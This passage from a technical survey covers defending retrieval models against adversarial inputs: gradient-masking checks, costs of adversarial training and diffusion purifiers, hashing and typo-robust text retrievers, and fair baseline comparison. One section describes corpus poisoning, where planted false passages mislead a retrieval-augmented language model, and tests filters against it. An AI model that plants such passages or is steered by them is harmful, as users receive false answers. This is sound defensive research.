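When circuitous scaling uses fixed sizes, n is 1 and the gradients are exact, so this test takes little more computation than an ordinary PGD attack. When the sizes are random, each draw is still differentiable. A developer could start with 20 draws, as in *NADD*, and increase the number until the robust accuracy stops falling. The final score should come from fresh draws, because the perturbation may fit the draws used to create it.

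Three further checks can expose gradient masking:

- Take many more steps, and restart the attack from different random points. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the earlier score was too high.
- Attack the encoder without the transformation, then submit the result to the full system. If this does more damage than the informed attack, the informed attack's gradients are misleading.
- Try an attack that needs no gradients, such as one that changes the image at random and keeps the changes that make the ranking worse. It should not beat the informed attack either.

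The developer should run the same attacks on the adversarially trained encoder without the transformation, giving each attack enough steps for its results to level off. An attack on a randomised defence may need a thousand steps where an attack on the encoder alone needs 32. If both get the same small number of steps, the transformation could appear to help only because it slows the attack down.

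## What the combination costs in accuracy, training and serving

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and makes training many times slower, but it does not slow down searches. An input transformation runs on every query. Resizing the image takes almost no compute, but a diffusion purifier can erase details needed for the search, take several seconds per image and require too much compute to test thoroughly.

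### Clean accuracy with and without scaling

Gong and colleagues measured clean accuracy on Market-1501 for each part of the combination. The offline rows with adversarial training are averages over three models, each trained against a different attack.

| Defence | Re-ranking | Rank-1 (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 90.2 | 84.7 |
| Scaling | yes | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| Offline adversarial training | yes | 86.4 | 76.9 |
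| Offline adversarial training and scaling | yes | 86.3 | 76.1 |
| None | no | 88.4 | 72.2 |
| GOAT | no | 87.5 | 66.9 |
| GOAT and scaling | no | 88.0 | 68.3 |

Offline adversarial training lowers Rank-1 by 3.8 points and mAP by 7.8 points. Adding scaling lowers them by another 0.1 and 0.8 points, so the training accounts for about nine tenths of the total loss in mAP. With GOAT, scaling raises both scores slightly. Differences this small mean little, because Gong and colleagues report the clean mAP of their joint defence as 85.0% in one table and 84.3% in another.

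Re-ranking can hide some of the joint defence's loss in clean accuracy. Without re-ranking, the joint defence's clean mAP is 1.9 points below the undefended model's on Market-1501 and 4.5 points below on Duke. With re-ranking, it is 0.3 points above on Market-1501 and 2.3 points below on Duke. The scores without re-ranking are the relevant ones for a system that doesn't re-rank.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also depends heavily on the data and the network. On CUHK03, a small re-ID dataset, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the clean Rank-1 of a ResNet-50 from 44.4% to 16.1%, but that of APNet only from 35.5% to 24.1%, which left APNet ahead. Using a larger network may not help much. On Market-1501, an undefended ResNet-101 has a clean mAP of 86.1% and a ResNet-50 has 78.5%, but after adversarial training the scores are 69.6% and 67.2%.

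Published results on unfamiliar data conflict, so a developer can't use them to predict the loss in accuracy. Gong and colleagues found that GOAT lowered clean Rank-1 from 36.1% to 23.6% for models trained on Market-1501 and tested on Duke, but raised it from 45.7% to 47.3% for models trained on Duke and tested on Market-1501. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly helped the model trained on Market-1501 and tested on Duke (27.7% to 29.4%) but hurt the one trained on Duke and tested on Market-1501 (53.5% to 45.3%).

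### Transformations that remove useful detail

Scaling preserves clean accuracy on Market-1501 partly because the photographs are already so small. Other transformations discard more information. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that strong compression lowers clean accuracy, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place. Wang, Sun and colleagues make a similar point about random blurring in face authentication.

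Diffusion purification has the same problem, and the mathematics helps explain why. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, gives a limit on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert \hat x-x\rVert\le\lVert r\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s,$$

where r is the perturbation, γ increases with the amount of noise added, and C_δ and C_s don't depend on that amount. For an unattacked image r is zero, but the other two terms remain and grow with the noise. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that clean images suffer.

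In two experiments, stronger purification raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. When the same paper used DiffPure to protect a classifier that recognises smiles, adding more noise raised robust accuracy from 55.7% to 59.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 87.6%. With *PurSAMERE*, stronger purification on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 48.2% to 69.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 85.7%.

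Speaker verification is closer to retrieval, because it compares the embeddings of two recordings. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tests AudioPure, a diffusion purifier for audio. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

| Diffusion steps | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Clean, noise only (%) | Attacked, noise only (%) |
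|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 69.35 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 5.70 | 5.95 |

A single step more than doubles the error on clean recordings, and further steps make the results worse both with and without an attack. In the last two columns, the system adds the noise but skips the denoising. The results hardly change, so most of the protection and most of the lost accuracy seem to come from the noise. A network trained to choose the noise for each recording reduced the error on clean recordings to 1.75%. However, the attack in the table did not account for the purifier, so an attacker who knew about it could do more damage.

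The loss could be larger in a fine-grained search, where items differ only in small details. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) shows purified images in which an aeroplane has lost a wing and a cat's ears have become smoother. A classifier may still recognise both, but a search for one bird species among 200 could fail if purification removes the detail that distinguishes that species.

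*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that a pretrained purifier can reduce accuracy on images unlike its training data, such as those with altered colours, even if accuracy on the usual clean test set looks fine. In re-ID, colours vary from camera to camera, so a developer should test the purifier on each camera separately.

### Training time

An attack with k steps needs k forward and backward passes through the encoder, and the weight update needs one more, so Zhou and Patel count each update as k + 1 passes. The actual time can be longer. The table gives the seconds per epoch that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues measured on one A6000 graphics card with an eight-step attack.

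| Network and dataset | Normal | Adversarial | Their extended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Market-1501 | 20.7 | 328.5 | 545.5 |
| ResNet-50, Duke | 25.5 | 420.5 | 627.0 |
| APNet, Market-1501 | 26.5 | 405.5 | 637.5 |
| APNet, Duke | 33.5 | 519.5 | 774.5 |

Adversarial training takes 15 to 17 times as long as normal training, rather than the nine times expected from the number of passes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The attack also has to compute distances to reference images, which may account for some of the gap.

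For the ResNet-50 on Market-1501, 120 epochs take about 41 minutes with normal training, 11 hours with adversarial training and 18 hours with the extended method. The extended method takes roughly 50% to 65% longer than adversarial training, although Zhou, Zhao and colleagues call the two comparable. The seven extra hours of training raise mAP under FNA from 28.4% to 32.0%. The 18 hours don't include training the diffusion model that generates some of the method's images.

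#### Cheaper attacks

The simplest way to reduce computation is to take fewer attack steps. On Cars, Zhou and Patel's Hardness Manipulation with the intra-class term did better with eight steps (clean R@1 61.7%, ERS 47.9) than with 32 (60.2% and 46.0). On SOP, eight steps gave a higher clean R@1 and almost the same ERS. Eight steps need nine passes instead of 33. Two steps need only three passes, but they give ACT an ERS of 5.8 on CUB, compared with 31.3 for eight steps.

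A developer can also attack fewer images. Kira and colleagues attack one image in four, since only the queries need perturbations. In a batch of 80, they run five attack steps on 20 images and train on the results, which adds 120 image passes to the 80 for the clean images. An update takes roughly 2.5 times as much computation as clean fine-tuning, not counting some forward passes without gradients. Attacking all 80 images with five steps and training only on the results would take six times as much as clean fine-tuning.

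Reusing gradients could save more computation. A single backward pass can give the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Free Adversarial Training, a method for classifiers, uses both to update the model and the attack together. Zhou and Patel suggest using it with Hardness Manipulation, whose steps have the same direction as steps that raise the triplet loss, but they did not test this. There are at least two difficulties: a triplet with zero loss gives no gradient to reuse, and the attack must still stop at the chosen hardness.

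#### Training through the transformation

A fixed resizing adds almost no time to a training step. With a random transformation, the attack has to average its gradients over n draws at every step, so an update with k attack steps needs about kn + 1 passes. In the timings for the ResNet-50 on Market-1501, each attack step adds about 38 seconds per epoch. With 20 draws per step, adversarial training would take almost nine days instead of 11 hours.

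A diffusion purifier slows training even more. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that DiffPure takes 5.5 seconds per image on ImageNet at its weakest setting. At that rate, purifying 10,000 training images once takes 15 hours. An eight-step attack needs nine purifications per image, so each epoch would take more than five days, before counting the backward passes. Even a purifier that takes 0.2 seconds per image would need five hours per epoch, or 25 days for 120 epochs. Training the encoder adversarially first and adding the purifier afterwards is more realistic, although the encoder then never learns to handle purified images.

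### Time per query

The lightweight filters in DRIFT's own defence take negligible time, and resizing a small photograph four times should too. Among the faster purifiers, *DBLP* (2025) shortens the diffusion process by training a model to take much larger steps, and *ZeroPur* (2024) needs no training. The next table gives reported times per ImageNet image, except for DBLP, whose time is per sample. The hardware differs, so only large differences are meaningful.

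| Defence | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| *DRIFT* | 0.0004 |
| *DBLP* | 0.2 |
| *ZeroPur* | 0.5 |
| *NADD*, 10 to 200 diffusion steps | 1.2 to 24.7 |
| DiffPure, three noise levels | 5.5 to 17.1 |
| MimicDiffusion | 156 |

Someone searching may accept a wait of 0.2 seconds, but probably not 5.5 seconds. DiffPure also needs about 7 GB of graphics memory, compared with 0.03 GB for DRIFT's filters.

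Taking fewer denoising steps saves time, but the effect on accuracy depends on the sampler, which is the rule for removing the noise. Li, Sun and colleagues reduced the number of steps from 100 to one on CIFAR-10. With DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 17.6%. With DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41%. A DDIM-type sampler with very few steps is therefore a reasonable first choice for developers using a purifier.

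#### Encoding the gallery again

The developer has to re-embed the whole gallery after adversarial training, so resizing the gallery images at the same time adds very little work.

Purifying the gallery can take much longer than embedding it. Purifying the 19,732 gallery images of Market-1501 would take about 30 hours on one graphics card at 5.5 seconds per image, or 66 minutes at 0.2 seconds. Every new image also needs purifying before it enters the gallery. Purifying only the queries avoids this work, but the search then compares purified queries with unpurified gallery images, which may lower clean accuracy.

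#### Different results for the same query

A random transformation can change a ranking even when nobody attacks the system. If a query's embedding moves by at most δ between draws, each distance also changes by at most δ, so the first result is certain to stay first only if the second is more than 2δ farther away. If the top two results are at distances of 0.60 and 0.63, a shift of more than 0.015 could swap the results.

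Diffusion purifiers may well cause shifts of this size, since *Keep It Real* shows three visibly different outputs for the same input. An operator who repeats a search could then get a different person. Averaging the embeddings over several draws reduces the variation, but 20 draws take 20 times as long. Using the same random seed for every search removes the variation.

Some encoders can give the same image different embeddings even without a random transformation. SuperVLAD compares the images in a batch with each other, so an image's embedding depends on the rest of the batch. Kira and colleagues therefore encoded each image on its own in their tests. A public search service would have to do the same, or a user's results could depend on other users' queries.

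### Time for a proper test

Testing a model can take longer than training it. Kira and colleagues report that a 20-step attack on all 27,592 queries of the Nordland dataset takes about 6.6 hours for each model and budget. This is roughly 0.86 seconds per query, or 0.043 per step. They therefore attacked at most 1,000 queries per dataset, spaced evenly to cover whole routes. At the same speed, a 20-step attack on 1,000 queries takes 14 minutes and a 100-step attack takes 72 minutes.

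A random transformation multiplies this time by the number of draws per step. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step needs 2,000 backward passes per query. At 0.043 seconds per pass, it takes 86 seconds per query, 24 hours for 1,000 queries and more than 27 days for the full dataset. *PurSAMERE* describes tests with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, which need 4,000 passes per query.

With a diffusion purifier, each pass is also much slower. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports 50 to 150 network evaluations per attack step, so its main tests use only 512 images. To check this sample, the paper compares other defences' scores under attack on the same images with published scores for the full test set. Most differed by less than 1.5 points, but one differed by three. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a large improvement but not a small one.

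The successful attack in *Keep It Real* ran at 16 images per day on each graphics card. At that speed, attacking 1,000 queries would take two months on one card, and attacking all 3,368 queries of Market-1501 would take seven months. The failed attack in the same paper had already used about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time.

A developer can save some time by running a short attack first and using the long one only on queries that survive. Queries that fail on the clean image need no attack. In Zhou, Zhao and colleagues' tests on Market-1501, about 52% of queries still returned a correct first result after a 16-step FNA attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so a developer could skip the longer attack on nearly half of the queries.

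## Adapting the procedure to hash codes and to text

PGD requires an input that can change in tiny steps and a distance that changes smoothly with it. Hashing systems store each embedding as a short binary code, so distances change in jumps. In text search, the input consists of words, which cannot change in tiny steps as pixel values can. Both cases require a substitute for the plain gradient step.

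### Binary codes and the sign function

A hashing model computes K numbers for an image and keeps only their signs, which gives a code b = sign(f(x)) of K values, each −1 or +1. A 64-bit code takes up eight bytes, whereas an embedding of 2,048 numbers at four bytes each takes up 8,192. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two codes differ:

$$D_H(b_1,b_2)=\tfrac12\bigl(K-b_1^{\top}b_2\bigr).$$

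Like rounding, the sign function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no signal even when a perturbation lowers one of the K numbers from 0.9 to 0.1 and so nearly flips that bit. The usual remedy is to compute gradients with tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to +1, in place of sign.

The tanh function also has flat regions. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses tanh(αf(x)), where α is 0.1 for the first 50 attack steps and rises to 1 over the next 50. When f(x) = 5, the gradient is about 0.0002 with α = 1 and 0.08 with α = 0.1. Each pixel's gradient is a sum over all the bits, so a bit with a gradient of 0.0002 has almost no influence on the direction of the attack step.

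Yuan and colleagues add a small quantisation loss, which pulls the tanh outputs towards −1 and +1 so that they match the codes the system will store. This loss also pushes outputs into the flat regions of tanh, where gradients are close to zero. An evaluator who attacks with α = 1 throughout could therefore mistake small gradients for robustness.

### Choosing the code to defend

The older defence for hashing, ATRDH, perturbs each training image towards a randomly chosen target, then trains the model to bring the perturbed image's code back to the clean image's code. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) calls it the first effective adversarial training for hashing. However, a random target makes the attack weak, and the clean image's code may represent the image's content poorly.

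Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, compute a better code to defend, which they call the centre code. It should be close to the codes of relevant images (the positives) and far from those of irrelevant ones (the negatives). Yuan and colleagues use the same formula under the name mainstay code:

$$b^{*}=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i}w_i\,b_i^{(p)}-\frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{j}b_j^{(n)}\Bigr).$$

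N_p and N_n are the numbers of positives and negatives, and w_i is higher for positives that share more labels with the image. The formula gives the exact optimum because the Hamming distance is a sum over bits, so each bit can be chosen separately.

Suppose K is 4 and an image has three positives and two negatives, all with weight 1.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
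| Positive | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Positive | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Negative | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Negative | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean of positives minus mean of negatives | 1 | 1.33 | −2 | −0.67 |
| Centre code | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Two of the three positives have +1 in the last bit, but so do both negatives, so the centre code takes −1 there. Its mean distance is 1 from the positives and 3.5 from the negatives. A majority vote among the positives would give +1 in the last bit and mean distances of 0.67 and 2.5, a smaller gap.

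The training attack pushes the image's code away from b* by maximising

$$-\frac1K\,(b^{*})^{\top}\tanh\bigl(\alpha f(x+r)\bigr),$$

and the weight update lowers the same quantity, together with the ordinary hashing loss on clean images. (CgAT uses the network's tanh outputs without the changing α.) With a fixed code to defend, PGD can attack each image on its own, as it would for a classifier, which a triplet loss doesn't allow. CgAT takes seven attack steps per batch and updates the stored codes after each batch, so the centre codes follow the model as it trains.

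### Hashing results under attack

The next table gives mAP in per cent for 32-bit codes with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each cell lists the results for the undefended model, ATRDH and CgAT, in that order. HAG pushes the query's code away from its clean code, and SDHA pushes it away from the codes of all relevant images. The last attack uses the centre code and 100 steps.

| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
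|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 / 76.7 / 77.1 | 82.2 / 70.4 / 72.1 | 60.5 / 48.0 / 54.1 |
| HAG | 26.7 / 38.2 / 49.9 | 17.2 / 47.2 / 64.6 | 9.2 / 29.2 / 47.4 |
| SDHA | 19.3 / 39.2 / 53.4 | 17.8 / 46.1 / 64.2 | 10.1 / 29.5 / 40.4 |
| Centre code | 17.0 / 28.0 / 37.9 | 9.9 / 30.8 / 54.4 | 8.9 / 22.6 / 34.2 |

CgAT beats ATRDH in every comparison, on both clean and attacked images. Scores under HAG and SDHA overstate the robustness of both defences, however. On FLICKR-25K, the centre-code attack lowers CgAT's score by another 12 to 16 points. ATRDH can also be a very poor baseline. On NUS-WIDE with CSQ, another hashing method, it scores 18.3% under HAG, compared with 19.9% for the undefended model and 46.3% for CgAT.

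These numbers look much better than those for re-ID because the task is easier. An image counts as relevant if it shares at least one label with the query, and the NUS-WIDE test has only 21 labels.

Yuan and colleagues' version has a similar advantage under its own strongest attack. Averaged over four code lengths, it beats ATRDH by 6.7 points on FLICKR-25K, 11.6 on NUS-WIDE and 8.7 on MS-COCO. But its clean mAP on NUS-WIDE is about five points lower than ATRDH's, so part of the gain there may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

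They also check the attack itself by searching directly with the code it aims for, which gives the mAP of a perfectly successful attack. For undefended 32-bit codes on NUS-WIDE, that mAP is 11.8%. PGD reaches 63.9% after one step, 13.5% after ten and 12.0% after 100, so more steps could hardly help. An evaluator can run the same check on a defended model, but a gap between the two mAPs could mean either that the attack is weak or that the defence works.

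### Dense retrievers and rerankers

A dense retriever is the text version of the encoders described so far, usually built on BERT, a pretrained language model. A reranker reads the query and one passage together and outputs a score, like the networks that compare two images at once. A reranker can be more accurate than a dense retriever, but it doesn't allow the system to index the collection in advance (*On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, 2022). Search systems therefore often retrieve a short list with a dense retriever and reorder it with a reranker.

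Most of the experiments below use MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with queries from the Bing search engine. The usual score is MRR@10, the mean over queries of 1/rank for the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten.

Text has no direct equivalent of a pixel budget, so researchers limit how many characters or words may change, or allow only changes that should preserve the meaning.

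### Training on misspelled queries

A single typo can badly distort a query because of how BERT splits words into tokens. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) gives the example of "information", which is one token, and "infromation", which becomes four: "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". MS MARCO queries average about seven tokens, and a single typo usually changes two or three of them.

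*Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2021) introduces typo-aware training, in which the developer misspells some of the training queries by randomly inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, and otherwise trains as usual.

Their 2022 method makes two further changes. CharacterBERT builds one embedding per word from its letters, so a misspelled word remains a single unit. Self-teaching then trains the model to score passages the same way for a misspelled query q′ as for the correct query q. The scores for each query go through a softmax, which turns them into shares s that add up to one, and the loss is

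$$L=L_{\text{rank}}(q)+\sum_{p}s(q',p)\,\ln\frac{s(q',p)}{s(q,p)}.$$

If three passages have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the correct query but 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the misspelled one, the second term is 0.35. It is zero when the shares match. Training treats the correct query's shares as fixed in this term, so the model can't lower the loss by making the correct query worse. This resembles FARE's anchor, but the target comes from the current model instead of a frozen copy.

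The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO in per cent.

| Encoder | Training | Correct queries | Misspelled queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 32.5 | 13.6 |
| BERT | typo-aware | 32.5 | 21.5 |
| BERT | self-teaching | 33.1 | 22.8 |
| CharacterBERT | ordinary | 32.7 | 15.9 |
| CharacterBERT | typo-aware | 33.1 | 25.1 |
| CharacterBERT | self-teaching | 32.5 | 26.3 |

Replacing BERT with CharacterBERT adds only 2.3 points under ordinary training, so most of the gain comes from training on typos. Typo training also helps more than a loss that compares correct and misspelled queries. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022), the loss alone raised MRR@10 on misspelled queries from 11.8% to 15.4%, typo training alone raised it to 18.5%, and the two together raised it to 19.5%.

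Unlike adversarial training on images, typo training barely reduces clean accuracy, probably in part because the typos are random. Zhuang and Zuccon describe self-teaching as adversarial training, but it has no inner maximisation, because neither training nor testing includes a search for the most damaging typo. The results are therefore good evidence of robustness to accidental typos but weak evidence of robustness to attacks. To prepare for attackers, a developer could generate, say, 20 misspellings of each training query and keep the one with the highest loss. This takes 20 forward passes through the query encoder and no gradients with respect to the text.

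The method's value against accidental typos depends on how common they are. In a test with 60 real misspelled queries and their corrections, CharacterBERT with self-teaching outperformed the ordinary BERT retriever once about 8% of queries contained typos, but the difference became statistically significant only at about 30%. The research group Webis (2024) puts the share of queries with typos at 26%.

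#### Adding typos to pretraining

*Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* (Zhuang, Shou and colleagues, 2023) introduces ToRoDer, a method that starts earlier, during pretraining. The encoder reads passages in which about 30% of the words are hidden and another 30% misspelled. A small second network has to recover the original words from the encoder's single embedding and the remaining text. This network is too weak to guess well from the remaining text alone, so the encoder has to put information about the correct words into the embedding.

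After fine-tuning with self-teaching, ToRoDer reaches an MRR@10 of 38.3% on misspelled queries and 40.8% on correct ones. SimLM does about as well on correct queries (41.0%) but drops to 23.6% on misspelled ones. CharacterBERT reaches 26.3% on misspelled queries, but the gap between it and ToRoDer exaggerates the benefit of typo pretraining, because ToRoDer also uses a stronger fine-tuning procedure.

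Artificial typos seem to be an adequate substitute for real ones. On data from a commercial search engine containing its users' typos, ToRoDer scored 74.4% after fine-tuning on artificial typos and 77.5% after fine-tuning on real ones.

### Word substitutions and perturbed word embeddings

A seller or spammer is more likely to edit a document than a query. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) trains against an attack that replaces words in documents to change their rank. It adds a term to the ordinary ranking loss:

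$$L=L_{\text{rank}}(D)+\lambda\,L_{\text{inv}}(D,D_{\text{adv}}).$$

Here D is the original list of documents for a query, D_adv is the attacked list, and λ is a weight. The second term penalises differences between the model's rankings of the two lists. As in self-teaching, the target is the model's own ranking of the unaltered text, so this term needs no additional labels.

These substitutions are chosen to do damage, unlike random typos, so the method is closer to adversarial training on images, but the search is harder. A document of 100 words with ten possible substitutes for each word has 1,000 single-word changes and 495,000 two-word changes. An attack has to narrow the search, for example by changing the most influential words first, and may miss the worst combination. A substitution may also change the document's meaning. The document's rank should then change too, but the penalty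 trains the model to ignore the difference.

The third option avoids the search by attacking the word embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token. These are continuous, so the developer can run PGD on them as if they were pixels, with a limit on how far each vector may move. This attack takes about as many passes through the model as an image attack with the same number of steps.

But the perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any real word. They also can't imitate a typo that splits one token into four, because the attack leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Low loss on perturbed embeddings is therefore weak evidence of robustness to text that someone could type. It's best to treat training on them as a low-overhead addition and to measure its benefit on real typos and word substitutions.

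Self-teaching is the best supported of the three for accidental typos in queries. Word substitution is the natural choice when outsiders can edit the documents.

### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling checker is the text equivalent of an input transformation, and Zhuang and colleagues compare it with robust training in both of their studies. They use pyspellchecker, which follows simple rules, and Microsoft's Bing checker, which uses deep learning and a large amount of search data. The first two score columns give MRR@10 on MS MARCO. The last gives nDCG@10, which rewards placing the most relevant passages highest, on the 60 real misspelled queries. All scores are percentages.

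| System | Correct | Misspelled | Real typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyspellchecker, then CharacterBERT | 27.9 | 23.4 | 46.2 |
| Bing checker, then CharacterBERT | 32.6 | 30.5 | 71.4 |
| CharacterBERT with self-teaching | 32.5 | 26.3 | 47.3 |
| Bing checker, then SimLM | 40.8 | 38.4 | 65.9 |
| ToRoDer | 40.8 | 38.3 | 59.8 |

A good spell checker does better than self-teaching alone, and by a very large margin on real typos. ToRoDer catches up with the spell checker on artificial typos but scores six points lower on real ones. This gap is uncertain because ToRoDer's top ten results contain an average of 2.7 unjudged passages, which the score counts as irrelevant.

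A poor spell checker makes results worse for correctly spelled queries. The rule-based one lowers CharacterBERT's score on them from 32.7% to 27.9% because it changes words that were already right. Robust training is a better choice than a checker of this kind, and it adds little delay, since CharacterBERT takes about one millisecond longer per query than BERT.

Neither study combines a checker with a robust retriever, but the scores in the table suggest that the combination would add little. If a misspelled query can do no better than its correct version, a robust retriever behind the Bing checker could gain at most about two points on the artificial typos. On the real ones, CharacterBERT has almost nothing left to gain, since it scores 71.4% with the checker and 71.6% when a person has corrected the queries. The benefits of the checker and the robust retriever therefore overlap heavily.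 Combining them makes more sense with a weaker checker, set to correct only obvious mistakes so that it leaves correct queries alone.

All of this concerns accidental errors. An attacker who knows the spell checker could choose a typo that it corrects to the wrong word, so a robust retriever would receive a correctly spelled but different query.

### Passages planted in the collection

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a retriever finds. Anyone who can add text to the collection can try to influence the answers by planting passages, which is called corpus poisoning. The attacker may design a passage to be retrieved for one question or for many. A single passage, like a single image in the candidate attacks, can't lie close to queries that are far apart, but the attacker can plant one for each group of similar queries.

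Adversarial training fits this problem less well. The attacker writes a new passage instead of slightly changing an existing one, so there is no small budget within which the embedding should stay stable. A false passage about the right subject is also relevant in the usual sense, so the retriever would have to detect that it is false to rank it low.

In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) tested both training and filtering. They had a language model rewrite correct passages to include invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. They then trained a retriever with a triplet loss, using the query as the anchor, the correct passage as the positive and its false version as the negative.

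Their filter works after retrieval. It generates an answer from all five retrieved passages, then five more answers, each with one passage left out. For passage i, it computes

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\max(0,\Delta H_i),$$

where s_i is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. The filter discards the passage with the highest score before the final answer. The following results are for Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, with 10% poisoning. An attack succeeds if the false passage ranks above the correct one and misleads the language model.

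| Defence | Correct passage in top five | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial training | 31.9% | 7.2% |
| Filter | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Both | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training helps the retriever find correct passages but does little against the attack. At 5% poisoning, attack success was higher with it (9.1%) than without it (6.1%). These differences may be noise, because each condition had only 33 to 190 queries open to attack and one training run. The filter's perfect score is also uncertain. With no successes in 190 attempts, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, and with none in 33 attempts, about 9%.

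A more basic weakness of the filter is that it can miss two planted passages that make the same false claim, because removing either one hardly changes the answer. Kumar and colleagues describe this problem but have not measured it. They also left out attacks that use the retriever's gradients, and their false passages each target a single query. The experiment therefore doesn't show which defence works against passages optimised to be retrieved for many queries. Adversarial training might do better if such passages have unusual embeddings, but this would need testing with passages optimised against the retrained model.

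Filtering can also add computation and make retrieval less accurate. Generating six answers per question takes about six times as much computation as generating one, though a system can generate some of them in parallel. At 30% poisoning, the filter lowered the share of questions for which the adversarially trained retriever placed the correct passage in the top five from 31.8% to 27.4%.

An ordinary search engine generates no answers to compare, so it needs a defence that works on the retrieved passages. *ProGRank* (2026) reorders the results using only signals from the retriever, without further training or a language model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) also defends at the retrieval stage, and *GuardRAG* (2026) filters passages after retrieval. *ProGRank* notes that adaptive poisoning can weaken many defences, so a developer should test with an attacker who optimises passages against the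 filter and the retriever together. For now, filtering has had better results than adversarial training of the retriever against false passages aimed at single questions, so adversarial training is at most an addition to filtering.

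## Making the comparison with the baseline fair

Papers that propose a defence usually stress how far it beats adversarial training. That lead depends partly on the defence, but also on how well the baseline was trained and whether both models were tested in the same way. In one recent paper, differences in baseline training and testing account for most of the lead.

### A baseline copied from an earlier paper

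In November 2025, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compared their full defence with adversarial training on Market-1501. Under FNA with ε = 8/255, their defence reached 31.99% mAP and the baseline 8.57%, a lead of 23 points. They had taken the 8.57% from the 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues, which proposes a defence called DAS. For their ablation they trained the plain baseline themselves, and it reached 28.38%. The lead therefore has two parts:

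$$\underbrace{31.99-8.57}_{23.4}=\underbrace{(28.38-8.57)}_{19.8,\ \text{re-implementation}}+\underbrace{(31.99-28.38)}_{3.6,\ \text{new defence}}.$$

The same calculation works for the other attacks and for Duke. The table gives mAP in per cent at 8/255.

| Dataset and attack | Copied baseline | Retrained baseline | Full defence | Share of the lead from re-implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, FNA | 8.57 | 28.38 | 31.99 | 85% |
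| Market-1501, SMA | 22.85 | 45.38 | 50.13 | 83% |
| Market-1501, Metric-IFGSM | 17.97 | 33.97 | 37.61 | 81% |
| Duke, FNA | 7.47 | 23.76 | 26.02 | 88% |
| Duke, SMA | 18.46 | 40.40 | 40.74 | 98% |
| Duke, Metric-IFGSM | 16.64 | 27.04 | 31.23 | 71% |

Under SMA on Duke, the new defence adds only 0.34 points to a lead of 22.

The copied numbers may be correct, since they fit the scores that Bouniot and colleagues published for GOAT in 2020, a clean mAP of 69.95% and an mAP of 16.76% under FNA at the smaller budget of 5/255. The copied row may describe an older way of training. The retrained baseline has a lower clean mAP than the copied one (67.20% against 69.69%), so some of its robustness may come from giving up clean accuracy, but a loss of 2.5 points seems too small to explain a 20-point gain in robustness.

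Zhou, Zhao and colleagues list the settings for their own models but not for the copied row. To explain the gap, a reader would need to look up the training budget, attack steps, batch size, image size and number of epochs in Wei and colleagues' paper.

Copying results also distorts the comparison with DAS, which scores 12.70% under FNA on Market-1501. The retrained baseline is more than twice as robust, although DAS is supposed to improve on adversarial training. It is fairer to compare each defence with the baseline from its own paper. DAS then gains 4.1 points under FNA, 9.3 under SMA and 4.4 under Metric-IFGSM, while the newer defence gains 3.6, 4.8 and 3.6. This assumes that Wei and colleagues trained DAS and their baseline under the same settings, and gains may be easier from a low starting point. The results don't show whether the newer defence is better than DAS trained with the newer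 settings.

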